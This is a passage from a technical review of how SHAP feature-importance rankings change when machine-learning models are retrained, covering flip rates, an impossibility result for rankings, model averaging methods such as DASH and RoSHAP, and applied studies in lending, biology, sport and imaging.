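Global importance also varies with the sample of rows explained. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, explained an XGBoost model of bicycle rentals on 1,000 random samples of 50 rows each. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and the same ranking with the month and working-day features swapped appeared in 29.1%. Their method compares every pair of features across the explained rows, corrects for the number of comparisons and gives each feature a range of plausible ranks.

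These guarantees all apply to one trained model. With more sampling, the estimates converge on that model's exact SHAP values, but training with another seed might change those values. If the analyst draws every sample from the same 100 background rows, the certified ranking is also specific to those rows. TreeSHAP has no such sampling error, so it would pass automatically for any single row.

A statistical guarantee about how one model's features rank may not hold after retraining. If the data records body weight in both kilograms and pounds, the tests can show, at any confidence level the analyst chooses, that kilograms ranks above pounds in one model and below it in the next. Detecting this reversal requires explanations from more than one trained model.

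## Why correlated features swap ranks when a model is retrained

Two correlated features can swap places after retraining even when the data pin down their combined effect precisely. Linear regression shows why. Suppose an outcome depends on two standardised features with a correlation of ρ, each with a true coefficient of 0.3, and the unexplained variation has a standard deviation of s. With n rows, the fitted coefficients have

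$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1+\hat\beta_2)=\frac{2s^2}{n(1+\rho)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2)=\frac{2s^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

With 400 rows, s = 1 and ρ = 0.98, the sum of the coefficients is 0.6 give or take 0.05, but their difference is 0 give or take 0.5. One sample of rows could easily give coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1, and the next could give 0.1 and 0.5. The predictions would hardly change but the SHAP bars would swap, as with body weight in kilograms and pounds.

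### The column that gets the first split

In a boosted model, each new tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left. Suppose a table of tumours records both the perimeter and the area of the cell nuclei. The first tree could split on either almost equally well, so its choice depends on which rows it samples. Caraker and colleagues call the resulting advantage first-mover bias. In their account, a first split on perimeter uses up some of the signal that the two columns share, so area becomes less useful to later trees, while perimeter still fits the remaining errors slightly better. Over hundreds of trees, perimeter collects most of the splits and most of the SHAP credit. With another seed, the first tree might split on area, and area could then rank above perimeter.

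In their impossibility paper, Caraker and colleagues turn this account into a formula. With T trees and a correlation of ρ, the first column gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the other gets 1 − ρ² times as many. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the first column 5.3 times as many splits as the other, but in their simulations the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. For the deepest trees, it was already 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3, where the formula gives 1.1, so most of that imbalance had little to do with correlation.

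The formula assumes that the first column's signal is still intact for later trees, which is doubtful. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two standardised columns, A and B, with a correlation of 0.9, so its covariance with each column is 1.9. If the first step subtracts 0.1 × A, the covariance of the errors with A falls to 1.80, but their covariance with B falls only to 1.81, so the next step should favour B. A column may instead keep a lasting lead because the one chosen for the first split tends to fit the training rows slightly better, and that advantage persists for many rounds.

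The experiments support the broader claim that long sequences of trees concentrate credit. Caraker and colleagues simulated tables with 5,000 rows and 50 features, divided into ten groups of five equally important features. When the correlation within a group was 0.9, the top feature's share of its group's credit grew steadily as a single model got more trees, but stayed flat when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees. Averaging evens out any random imbalance, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

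A single model of about 15,000 trees also gave the least repeatable rankings at every correlation tested, including zero, where no feature could substitute for another. Its predictions were also worse, with an RMSE of 0.73 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary tuned model, so some of its instability may come from a poor fit.

### An impossibility proof

Whatever the mechanism, retraining can produce two equally good models that order a pair of features differently. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can then have all three of these properties:

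- It is *faithful* to each model, placing one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- It is *stable*, meaning that it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete*, meaning that it orders every pair of features.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose one model gives perimeter more importance than area, and another gives area more importance than perimeter.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them higher. Say it is perimeter.
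3. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so it also puts perimeter higher for the second model.
4. A ranking that is faithful to the second model must put area higher, which is a contradiction. Starting with area in step 2 leads to the same contradiction with the first model.

If perimeter and area were statistically interchangeable, swapping the two columns in the input to a model that favours perimeter would give a model that favours area and has the same expected accuracy. Real columns are rarely interchangeable, but when the difference between them is small, random variation in training may still produce either ranking.

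Correlation makes swaps more likely because it makes the gap in importance between two features noisier, as in the regression. The proof doesn't depend on correlation, though. Independent features with equal effects can also swap, and highly correlated features may never swap if one matters much more to the model.

An analyst therefore cannot have a feature ranking that is faithful to the models, stable under retraining, and complete. A SHAP ranking from one model is complete and faithful to that model, but may change after retraining. Alphabetical order is complete and stable but ignores the models. The method in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives up completeness. It ranks one feature above another only if that order holds in every model that performs well enough, and leaves other pairs unranked.

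Requiring unanimity also keeps the reported orderings consistent. If every model ranks A above B and B above C, then every model ranks A above C. A majority vote can't guarantee this, because three models with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB give majorities for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### How often a pair flips

The chance of a swap depends on how large the average gap is compared with its variation. For each retrained model, let D be the importance of one feature minus that of the other. Suppose D has a mean of Δ, which is positive, and a standard deviation of σ across runs. A run puts the two features in the minority order when D is negative. If D is roughly normal, the probability of this is

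$$\text{flip rate} = P(D<0) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If Δ is 0.02 and σ is 0.05, the ratio is 0.4 and the flip rate is about 34%.

Averaging the importances from M independently trained models leaves the mean gap at Δ but shrinks its standard deviation to σ/√M. The average then has the wrong order with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ). This is 5% when Δ√M/σ is 1.645, so the number of models needed is

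$$M = 1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

In the example this comes to 16.9, or 17 models:

| Models averaged | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 17 | 5% |
| 25 | 2% |

Nobody knows Δ and σ in advance, so Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating them from five pilot models. In the example, however, the mean gap over five models has a standard error of 0.05/√5, or 0.022, which is larger than the true gap. Overestimating the gap by one standard error would make four models seem enough, while underestimating it by the same amount would raise the estimate to more than a thousand.

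The normal approximation can also overestimate how often correlated features swap ranks. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, it was accurate for most pairs with Δ/σ above 0.5. Below that, it predicted an average flip rate of 40%, but the observed rate was 18%. One possible reason is that many of these pairs involve features that the models rarely use. If both features have zero importance in most runs, those runs are ties instead of flips. The 34% in the example may therefore be too high for a typical real pair with the same ratio.

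Some flip rates in the paper measure how often a retrained model ranks two features in the less common order, and others measure how often two retrained models disagree on the order, so the two kinds are not directly comparable. If each model has a 34% chance of producing the less common order, two models disagree 45% of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). The disagreement rate can slightly exceed 50% in a finite sample. When 30 models split evenly, 225 of the 435 possible pairs disagree, or 51.7%.

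### A significant gap can still flip

To decide which pairs to trust, Caraker and colleagues test whether the mean gap differs from zero:

$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

They interpret a Z of 1.96 or more as showing that the ranking is stable, with a flip rate of at most about 2.5%. But their own formula gives a flip rate of Φ(−Z/√M). With M = 25 models, a Z of 1.96 means the gap is only 0.39 standard deviations, so about 35% of single runs still reverse the order. The test concerns the average of 25 runs, but an analyst who trains one model sees a gap with five times the standard deviation.

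| Models in the test | Single-run flip rate when Z = 1.96 | Z needed for a flip rate of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 35% | 9.8 |
| 100 | 42% | 19.6 |

If you train enough models, almost every pair of features will pass a significance test, but the ranking from any single run will be no more stable. The flip rate, which is how often two features swap ranks between runs, is a better way to judge a single SHAP plot.

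In the breast tumour data, about 170 of the 435 pairs of features had a flip rate above 10%. The Z-test flagged 47 pairs, all of them unstable, but passed the other 120 or so unstable pairs. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to distrust a pair's ranking, but passing is only weak evidence that the ranking is stable. With only five models, the cut-off should be 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because five runs give a poor estimate of σ. At 1.96, about 12% of pairs with no true gap would pass as having one.

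Caraker and colleagues also offer a quicker screen that needs only one model. It compares the share of trees that split on each feature and flags the pair as unstable if the shares are similar. This caught 27% of the unstable pairs in the tumour data. It can miss the pairs that first-mover bias would affect most, because a model that has come to rely on perimeter will split on it far more often than on area. The screen would then pass the pair as stable, even if retraining with another seed reversed their ranking.

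### Tumours, loans and benchmark datasets

The clearest example in the tumour data is worst perimeter and worst area, which describe the largest cell nuclei in each sample and have a correlation of 0.98. When Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models, these two features swapped ranks in 48% of runs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Mean area and mean concave points (a measure of dents in the outline) have a correlation of 0.82 but swapped ranks in only 2% of runs, because one feature was clearly more important than the other.

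The researchers then trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

The paper's introduction describes this result as the most important feature changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure that. The unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking. The paper also calls 68% a lower bound, because testing 20 models often misses a pair whose true flip rate is just over 10%. But a pair with a true flip rate of only 5% also has a 7.5% chance of flipping in at least three of 20 runs, which is enough to count as unstable. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the pairs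 were independent. This may partly explain why datasets with many features nearly always counted as unstable.

In lending data, some correlated features swap ranks and others don't. Data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a US lender, include three correlated pairs, such as age and length of credit history, which have a correlation of 0.86. All three pairs were stable. Age was about three times as important as length of credit history, and Z was above 36 for every pair, far above the stricter thresholds.

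Caraker and colleagues got a very different result when they simulated loan denials. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. The simulation had 10,000 applications, with three unrelated features and five income features, including salary and bonus, that had correlations of 0.7 with each other. They trained 25 models and took each applicant's top SHAP feature as the main reason for denial. For 43% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the main reason changed depending on the model. This percentage appears to include anyone for whom at least one of the 25 models gave a different reason, so two models chosen at random would disagree less often.

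How often correlated features swap ranks also depends heavily on how the simulation is set up. The paper opens with a lender whose models rank income first about half the time and debt-to-income ratio first the other half, with a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 between the two. In the paper's own simulated credit data, those two features had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped ranks in only 8% of runs. Income and credit score, with a correlation of 0.98, never swapped.

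Without row or column sampling, the seed has no effect on XGBoost, so all 50 models trained on the tumour data gave identical rankings. To test whether that ranking was reliable, Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained 50 models on different random selections of 80% of the rows. This produced 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when the rows stayed the same and XGBoost sampled them at random for each tree. Fixing the seed or turning off sampling therefore hides most of the instability but doesn't remove it.

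Anyone who copies the paper's sample code would train the same model 25 times, because the code changes only the seed and XGBoost uses all rows and columns by default. The estimated σ would be zero, and the average would be no more reliable than a single model. Setting the row sample to 80%, as in the paper's survey, avoids this.

### Figures that do not agree

The paper's simulations give very different flip rates at the same correlation of 0.9:

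| Simulation | Flip rate for a single model |
|---|---|
| 20 features in four groups, 50 seeds | 48% |
| 27 combinations of XGBoost settings | 47% or more |
| 10 features in two groups, 1,000 rows | 19% |
| Two coefficients that differ by 0.2, coarse comparison | 48% |
| Two coefficients that differ by 0.2, finer comparison | 0% |

The last two rows conflict most sharply. Caraker and colleagues conclude from the finer comparison that the change from unstable to stable is sudden, but in the coarse one the flip rate falls gradually, from 48% at a difference of 0.2 to 19% at 0.7 and zero at 1.0. They also write that one effect must be nearly twice the other for the ranking to be stable at this correlation, which fits only the coarse comparison.

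Chance in the data might explain the gap between 48% and zero, but different definitions of the flip rate can't. If every model trains on the same simulated table, one feature may fit those rows better and rank higher every time, while in another table the two may be almost tied. With a new table for each seed, each feature would again rank higher about half the time. Whatever the cause, correlation alone doesn't determine the flip rate, and the figures from one simulation are a poor guide to another dataset.

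Another result looks better than it is. For worst perimeter and worst area, Caraker and colleagues measured how often averages of several models flipped:

| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 47% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

They conclude that averaging over 50 models makes the order stable, but they trained only 50 models. That gives only one group of 50, so there was no second average to compare it with, and the flip rate had to be zero. It would have been zero even for two identical columns with random importances.

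Their formula gives a more realistic figure. They estimate Δ/σ for this pair at about 0.15, so averaging 50 new models would still rank the two features in the wrong order about 14% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 120 models. The Z for the 50 models is 0.15 × √50, or about 1.1, so the two features would count as tied under their own test.

No fixed number of models can settle the order of every pair of features, because the number needed grows without limit as the gap between the two features approaches zero. According to the paper's summary, 25 models reduce the flip rate below 1%. They did in one simulation, but the rate was 3.7% in another, and on the tumour data the worst pair still flipped 48% of the time with each of three boosting programs.

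### Averaging the explanations of many models

Seed-averaging is the simplest way to use several models. The analyst trains, say, 30 models with the same settings and different seeds, explains the same rows with each, and averages the SHAP values. DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which Caraker and colleagues developed, adds some steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, letting each tree use only 10% to 50% of the columns. This forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group.
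2. Keep the models whose validation scores are close to the best.
3. Choose up to 30 of these, starting with the best and repeatedly adding the one whose use of features differs most from those already chosen.
4. Calculate SHAP values for each chosen model with TreeSHAP and average them, row by row and feature by feature.

Each method's score was the average Spearman correlation between the rankings it produced over many repetitions. The simulated data had within-group correlations of 0.9, and each repetition used a new table. For the tumour data, every repetition used the same rows, so those scores reflect only training noise.

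| Method | Stability, simulated data | Stability, tumour data |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| Best of 200 models | 0.964 | 0.339 |
| Seed-averaging | 0.977 | 0.862 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 0.925 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the tumour scores as 0.317 for the best of 200 models and 0.930 for DASH, from 20 repetitions.)

Choosing the best of 200 models didn't make the feature rankings more stable on the tumour data. Many settings performed about equally well, so a different one came out best each time and the ranking changed. Averaging over models helped a great deal, whichever method produced them. In the simulation, a random choice of 30 models from those that passed step 2 scored 0.976, so the selection in step 3 added almost nothing to stability.

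DASH has some advantages over seed-averaging. It was more stable on the tumour data and faster in the simulation, taking 140 seconds instead of 234, because it typically kept only about 12 models to explain. When the simulated outcome depended on curves and interactions, DASH scored 0.876 at a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.864 for seed-averaging and 0.798 for the best single model. With no correlation between features, the three methods were practically equal. Seed-averaging is probably enough for most analysts, and Caraker and colleagues say it is enough for anyone who needs only stability.

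Averaging over seeds does much less to reduce the variation that comes from the particular dataset. Another simulation combined seven datasets with seven training seeds to measure how much each contributed to the variation in importance. Compared with the best single model, DASH reduced the variation due to the training seed by 86%, but the variation due to the dataset by only 31%. All the averaged models are trained on the same dataset, so its chance correlations remain in the average.

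DASH, as described above, averages the signed SHAP values, so values with opposite signs cancel. In the impossibility paper, Caraker and colleagues use the same name for an average of the bar lengths. That average can make a feature look consistently important even when the models disagree about the direction of its effect.

Neither version will usually produce an exact tie. Caraker and colleagues prove that interchangeable features tie when each leads in the same number of models, but real averages will differ slightly, and a bar plot will sort them anyway. The analyst has to decide which gaps are too small to rank. The Z-test can help because it concerns averages, but its ties may not form neat groups. For example, A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly above C.

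### When one model made the decision

The main objection to averaging is that decisions come from one model, and the average may describe that model badly. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant mainly because of a low salary, with a SHAP value of −0.40 for salary and −0.02 for bonus. Over 25 retrained models, the two features average −0.21 each. A notice based on the average would list both salary and bonus as reasons. If the deployed model hardly uses bonus, an applicant who reapplies with a bigger bonus will be rejected again.

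Caraker and colleagues argue that the averaged reasons are more honest, because a notice that names salary alone depends on the seed. But if models trained with other seeds would have approved the loan, the rejection depended on the seed too. The law requires the principal reasons for the denial, which are most naturally taken from the model that issued it. Averaging would make the notice more stable, but it would hide the role of chance in a decision that is still just as arbitrary.

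The paper partly accepts this. It distinguishes between explaining one model and explaining what a type of model tends to learn, and says that averaging is for the latter. For debugging a deployed model, it recommends showing that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability, alongside the average. A rejected applicant would also be better served by seeing both than by seeing the average alone. DASH is even less suited than seed-averaging to explaining the deployed model, because its models differ in their settings as well as their seeds.

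Averaging is much easier to justify when the question isn't about a particular model. If the order of perimeter and area depends on the seed, a cancer researcher would be wrong to report either order as a finding. The average shows how important each feature tends to be in models trained with the same procedure on that dataset, and the flip rate shows which orderings another researcher could expect to reproduce.

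A lender could also remove the conflict by making decisions with the average. The Shapley formula only adds and averages model outputs, so for M models with the same background data,

$$\phi_i\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m\right)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_i(f_m)$$

If the lender made decisions with the average of the M models, the averaged signed SHAP values would be the exact SHAP values of the model that made the decision. For a classifier explained in log-odds, the lender would have to average the log-odds, not the probabilities. Every prediction would require running all M models, and a new set of M could still give somewhat different reasons, though the variation would shrink by a factor of √M. Caraker and colleagues don't propose this, and they present leaving the deployed model unchanged as an advantage of DASH.

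The unanimous orderings in *Partial Order in Chaos* also hold for the deployed model, as long as it is one of the models compared. If all 25 of a lender's models rank salary above age for an applicant, the lender can report that ordering without misdescribing the model that made the decision. However, one model with the reverse order is enough to remove an ordering. A pair with a 10% flip rate would have only a 7% chance of unanimous agreement in 25 independent runs. Unanimous agreement also doesn't prove that an ordering is stable, because a pair with a 5% flip rate would still reach it 28% of the time.

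## What repeated runs have shown in applied studies

Published studies rarely report flip rates for individual pairs of features. Most give a single number for how well two rankings agree, and the choice of agreement measure can change which model looks most stable. This happened in Balfaqih and Arief's *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, which used data on 5,964 shipments of HIV drugs and other health supplies to predict whether a shipment went by air rather than by truck or ship. The 47 features were four measurements, such as weight and quantity, and 43 yes-or-no columns for destination country and product type.

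### All 47 features or the top five

Balfaqih and Arief trained six models with each of 20 seeds and calculated KernelSHAP values for 100 test shipments per run. Over all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable rankings, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.92 across the 190 pairs of runs, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for a random forest and gradient boosting. For the top five features, the two tree models were the most stable, with Jaccard similarities of 0.76 and 0.80, while one small neural network had a similarity of only 0.38. Each seed also changed the split into training and test data, and therefore the shipments being explained, so these figures combine training noise with the effect of changing the rows.

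Most of the 47 features hardly matter, and 14 of the 38 countries had fewer than 20 shipments each. Features like these can distort a full-list correlation in either direction. If two runs agree exactly on the first five features but order the other 42 at random, the expected Spearman correlation is only 0.29, even though the top five haven't changed. The correlation is 0.99 if the features ranked 1 to 5 trade places with those ranked 6 to 10 and the rest keep their ranks, which leaves the two top-five lists with no features in common.

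The tree models scored low on the full list because the order of their lowest-ranked features was noisy. Between different types of model, the full rankings agreed more closely than the top-five lists. After averaging over seeds, the full rankings of any two models had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.98, because most columns had little importance in all six models. The top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five, and one pair of models shared only one feature.

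Balfaqih and Arief also checked whether SHAP was describing each model correctly. Replacing a model's top five features with their mean values changed its predicted probabilities by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for random features. The models therefore seem to have relied on different features, even though their accuracies differed by less than four points. Balfaqih and Arief advise a logistics team to act only on features that rank near the top in every model, such as quantity and the column for Nigeria.

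*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap for three network-security datasets. Across five cross-validation folds, the full SHAP rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.94, but the correlations were only 0.57 to 0.66 for the 7 to 12 entropy features the study was about. Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their rows, so models trained on separate samples would probably agree less.

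### Elite football models on university matches

A ranking can also be stable on one set of rows and unstable on another. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected data from 5,396 matches in Europe's top five leagues and trained models to predict goal difference from 17 match statistics, such as shots, passes and saves. They then explained the same models' predictions for 17 matches played by one university team in Taiwan, using five training seeds.

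They also compared SHAP with a second importance score, which measures how far the prediction changes when one statistic is moved towards a target one standard deviation from the elite average. All the figures below are Spearman correlations.

| Comparison | Elite matches | University matches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, different seeds | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Neural network, different seeds | 0.909 | 0.231 |
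| Random forest, SHAP against the second score | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Neural network, SHAP against the second score | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Tsai and colleagues suggest that unstable explanations reflect the lack of a settled hierarchy of what matters in university football. The forest's 0.988 counts against that reading. The network's instability more likely arises because the university matches differ from anything in its training data. Hooker and Mentch found that predictions differ most between neural networks on such data.

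The models were not trained on the results of university matches, and Tsai and colleagues did not report how well the models predicted those results. The explanations therefore show how models of elite football respond to university statistics, which may have little to do with what wins university matches. The forest gives nearly the same results with every seed, but those results could still be wrong about university football. Its two importance scores also disagree on the university data, partly because they measure different things. For example, the second score for passes rises if a student team completes far fewer passes than a professional one.

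### Proteins, lipids and metabolites

Biologists often use SHAP to choose molecules for follow-up experiments, so a ranking that changes with the seed can waste laboratory work. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2026) tests for such changes using data from human lung cells, some infected with influenza. The main dataset has 60 samples and about 2,500 features: 2,146 proteins, 241 lipids and 120 metabolites. The neural network processes each type of molecule in a separate branch, then combines the branches to predict whether the cells were infected.

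In one experiment, researchers added between 100 and 4,000 noise features to the metabolites and left the proteins unchanged. For each setting, they made ten runs, each with two networks trained on the original data and one trained on the enlarged data. They compared rankings using a weighted Kendall's tau, which measures how many pairs of molecules are in the same order in both rankings and gives more weight to the top ranks. The two original networks differed only in their random seed, so their agreement was the baseline. As the researchers added more noise features, the rankings of the real molecules moved further from the originals, and important metabolites dropped below proteins.

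They then tried to compensate by enlarging the metabolite branch and shrinking the protein branch as the noise grew. When the protein branch started with layers of 128 units, this kept the rankings steadier but made the predictions worse. When it started with 512 units, leaving the layer sizes unchanged gave steadier rankings. These results show that an architectural choice can move credit from one type of molecule to another, but they don't provide a rule for choosing layer sizes.

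Retraining with new starting weights and new dropout greatly changed the ranks of individual molecules. Some of the eight molecules with the best average rank fell to the middle of the list in some runs. Other molecules usually ranked near the bottom but occasionally came out near the top. A biologist who trained only one network could have picked one of these usually low-ranked molecules for an expensive experiment.

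Different lists of top molecules might still be equally good if the molecules were interchangeable. To test this, Claborne and colleagues trained random forests on only the top 10% of molecules from each network. For detecting infection, the average AUC was 0.98 to 1.00, compared with 1.00 for all the molecules. However, this task was so easy that many other selections might have done as well. The researchers also looked up the biological processes associated with each run's top molecules. The top ten processes also tended to differ between runs, so the changes were probably more than swaps within a pathway. However, these lists of processes are noisy, since changing a few molecules can alter which processes rank highest.

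### Thirty networks for one image

Image researchers had already measured training noise this way in 2023. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks for each combination of three architectures and two sets of photographs. For every pixel they calculated the mean attribution μ and the standard deviation σ across networks, then summarised each image by a signal-to-noise ratio:

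$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

Below 1, the variation between networks is larger than the average map. SHAP had the lowest ratio of the eight methods in all six combinations, from 0.25 to 0.42. The ratio also gives a rough idea of how similar two maps would be. If the noise is independent between networks, the expected cosine similarity is about SNR²/(1 + SNR²). For one architecture, ResNet18, and photographs from ten classes:

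| Method | SNR | Implied similarity, two networks | Implied similarity, two averages of 30 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| LIME (a simple model fitted around each prediction) | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, which brings it above 1 for every method. Woerl and colleagues stress that a low ratio doesn't make SHAP a bad description of a network. A method that follows each network closely will pick up more of the differences between networks. Some of SHAP's noise may come from its own sampling, which they did not measure separately. Grad-CAM leads partly because its maps are coarse and their values are positive, which leaves less room for two maps to differ.

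Fixing the starting weights raised the gradient's ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training images also mattered. Deeper networks were noisier and wider ones less noisy. Woerl and colleagues left vision transformers, a newer type of image network, to later research.

In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on each of 50 bootstrap resamples and computed SHAP values for a photograph of a ship that most of the models classified correctly. The highest SHAP value was on the water in one run and on the ship in another. They chose the photograph as an illustration and gave no ratio to compare with the 2023 results.

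Summaries of many maps can be much more stable than the individual maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks image regions by their attribution and correlates the rankings of different models to detect shortcuts. Most of these correlations stayed stable across training seeds even though the maps varied. The attribution method can also affect which network looks most stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three chest X-ray classifiers, all with an AUC above 0.99. The most stable maps came from InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but from DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++.

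### A score that rewards stability

RoSHAP turns the variation between runs into a ranking. The procedure works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap resample, train a model on it and calculate SHAP values for the rows left out.
2. Add up each feature's absolute SHAP values over those rows. Call the total U.
3. Repeat many times to get a distribution of U for each feature.
4. Score each feature by

$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

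Here P<sub>0</sub> is the share of runs in which U is zero, m is the median of the non-zero totals and s is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature scores high if it is active in most runs, has a large typical importance and varies little.

For example, a feature that is never zero, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, scores 50. A feature with a total of 12 in half the runs and zero in the rest has a standard deviation of 6, so it scores 0.5 × 144/6, or 12. An analyst who trained only one model would have about an even chance of ranking the second feature higher.

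Xiang and colleagues tested the score on a simulated table with 600 rows and 1,000 features, of which ten were related to a yes-or-no outcome. They used XGBoost throughout:

| Method | Real signals in the top 12 | Rank of the lowest-placed signal |
|---|---|---|
| RoSHAP, 1,000 models | 8 | 85 |
| RoSHAP, 10 models | 8 | 317 |
| SHAP, one model | 5 | 670 |
| LIME, one model | 6 | 999 |

Xiang and colleagues write that single-model SHAP placed four signals in the top 12, but their table shows five. The strongest signal had a SHAP value of zero in the single model, and repeated training corrected this. However, they did not compare RoSHAP with a plain average of SHAP importances over the same models, so the improvement may come from averaging rather than the RoSHAP formula.

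The RoSHAP study used real data from 72 leukaemia patients, with 7,129 gene measurements each. Three different splits into training and test sets all led to perfect classification, but with different top genes. Across 500 bootstrap runs, only about eight genes contributed consistently. Models using a few genes chosen by RoSHAP predicted about as well as those using genes chosen by other methods. However, good predictions don't show that the chosen genes are the right ones, because many different sets of genes can separate so few patients.

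The simulation shows more directly that features selected for stability can still be noise. After 1,000 models, four of the top 12 features were noise, the same number as after ten. Two of them ranked above the seventh-strongest signal, which came ninth. All the resamples came from the same 600 rows, so a noise feature that matched the outcome by chance in those rows kept its advantage.

The score can also lead researchers to reject real signals. If salt intake gets all the importance in some models and urinary sodium gets it all in others, each will look like the erratic feature in the example, even though the information they share is important in every model. Weak signals can also be rejected, since the two lowest-ranked signals in the simulation had no importance in 28% and 37% of the models.

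### Errors that every run repeats

Suppose each run's estimate of a feature's importance has an error b that all runs share, plus random variation with a standard deviation of σ. For the average of M independent runs, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

If b and σ are both 0.1, the typical error is 0.14 for one run and 0.10 for the average of a hundred runs. Repeating the hundred runs would give almost the same average each time, but it would still be off by about 0.1.

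Repeated runs may not expose a leaked outcome, meaning an input that gives away the answer. In an early version of *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset for monitoring water quality, a rule generated the labels from columns that the model also received as inputs. Those columns and their derived copies accounted for 99.7% of SHAP importance. The classifier had reconstructed the labelling rule, and any retrained model would almost certainly have done the same. SHAP helped here because the researchers knew how the labels were made and recognised the columns. Balfaqih and Arief avoided a similar problem by leaving out freight cost, which largely reflects whether a shipment goes by air.

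An association produced by a confounder, a common cause of a feature and the outcome, can be just as stable. Lewandowski (2026), in *The multi-omics fallacy in microbiome science*, gives the example that autistic people may have different gut bacteria because of their food preferences. A model could use the bacteria to predict autism with every seed, and the association would be real, but it would not show that bacteria affect brain development.

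Faulty preprocessing can create a pattern that is absent from the measurements. A 2020 paper in *Nature* reported that microbial DNA could distinguish 33 types of cancer, with most models 95% to 100% accurate. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) found that the normalisation step, meant to remove differences between laboratories, had given some cancers distinctive values. The highest-weighted feature for one adrenal cancer was a virus with no reads in any of the 79 samples. Normalisation had turned 71 of those zeros into the same number, 3.0789, and only 77 samples of other kinds had a value that low.

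To test how much this mattered, Gihawi and colleagues selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and trained a classifier for each of 32 cancers. The typical classifier detected 94% of its cancer's samples and correctly excluded 90% of the others. Feature importance came from the models' own weights, but SHAP would also have assigned importance to the false markers because the models used them. Repeating the analysis with new seeds or bootstrap resamples of the normalised table would have assigned importance to the same microbes.

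Shuffling the cancer-type labels after normalisation would have missed the error. It would have broken the link between the markers and the cancers, so the real model would have looked far better than chance. Gihawi and colleagues don't know exactly where the normalisation went wrong, but they suspect that it used information about the cancer types. If so, shuffling the labels before normalisation would have exposed the problem, because normalisation would have added markers for the shuffled labels too.

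The original team defended its findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, citing support from an independent group of patients. But all the authors later agreed to retract the 2020 paper, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin also withdrew a study that had used the same data to predict survival, after failing to reproduce its results with an updated pipeline. More than a dozen studies had reused the same data table, so agreement between research groups was weak evidence.

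### What a new year of data can test

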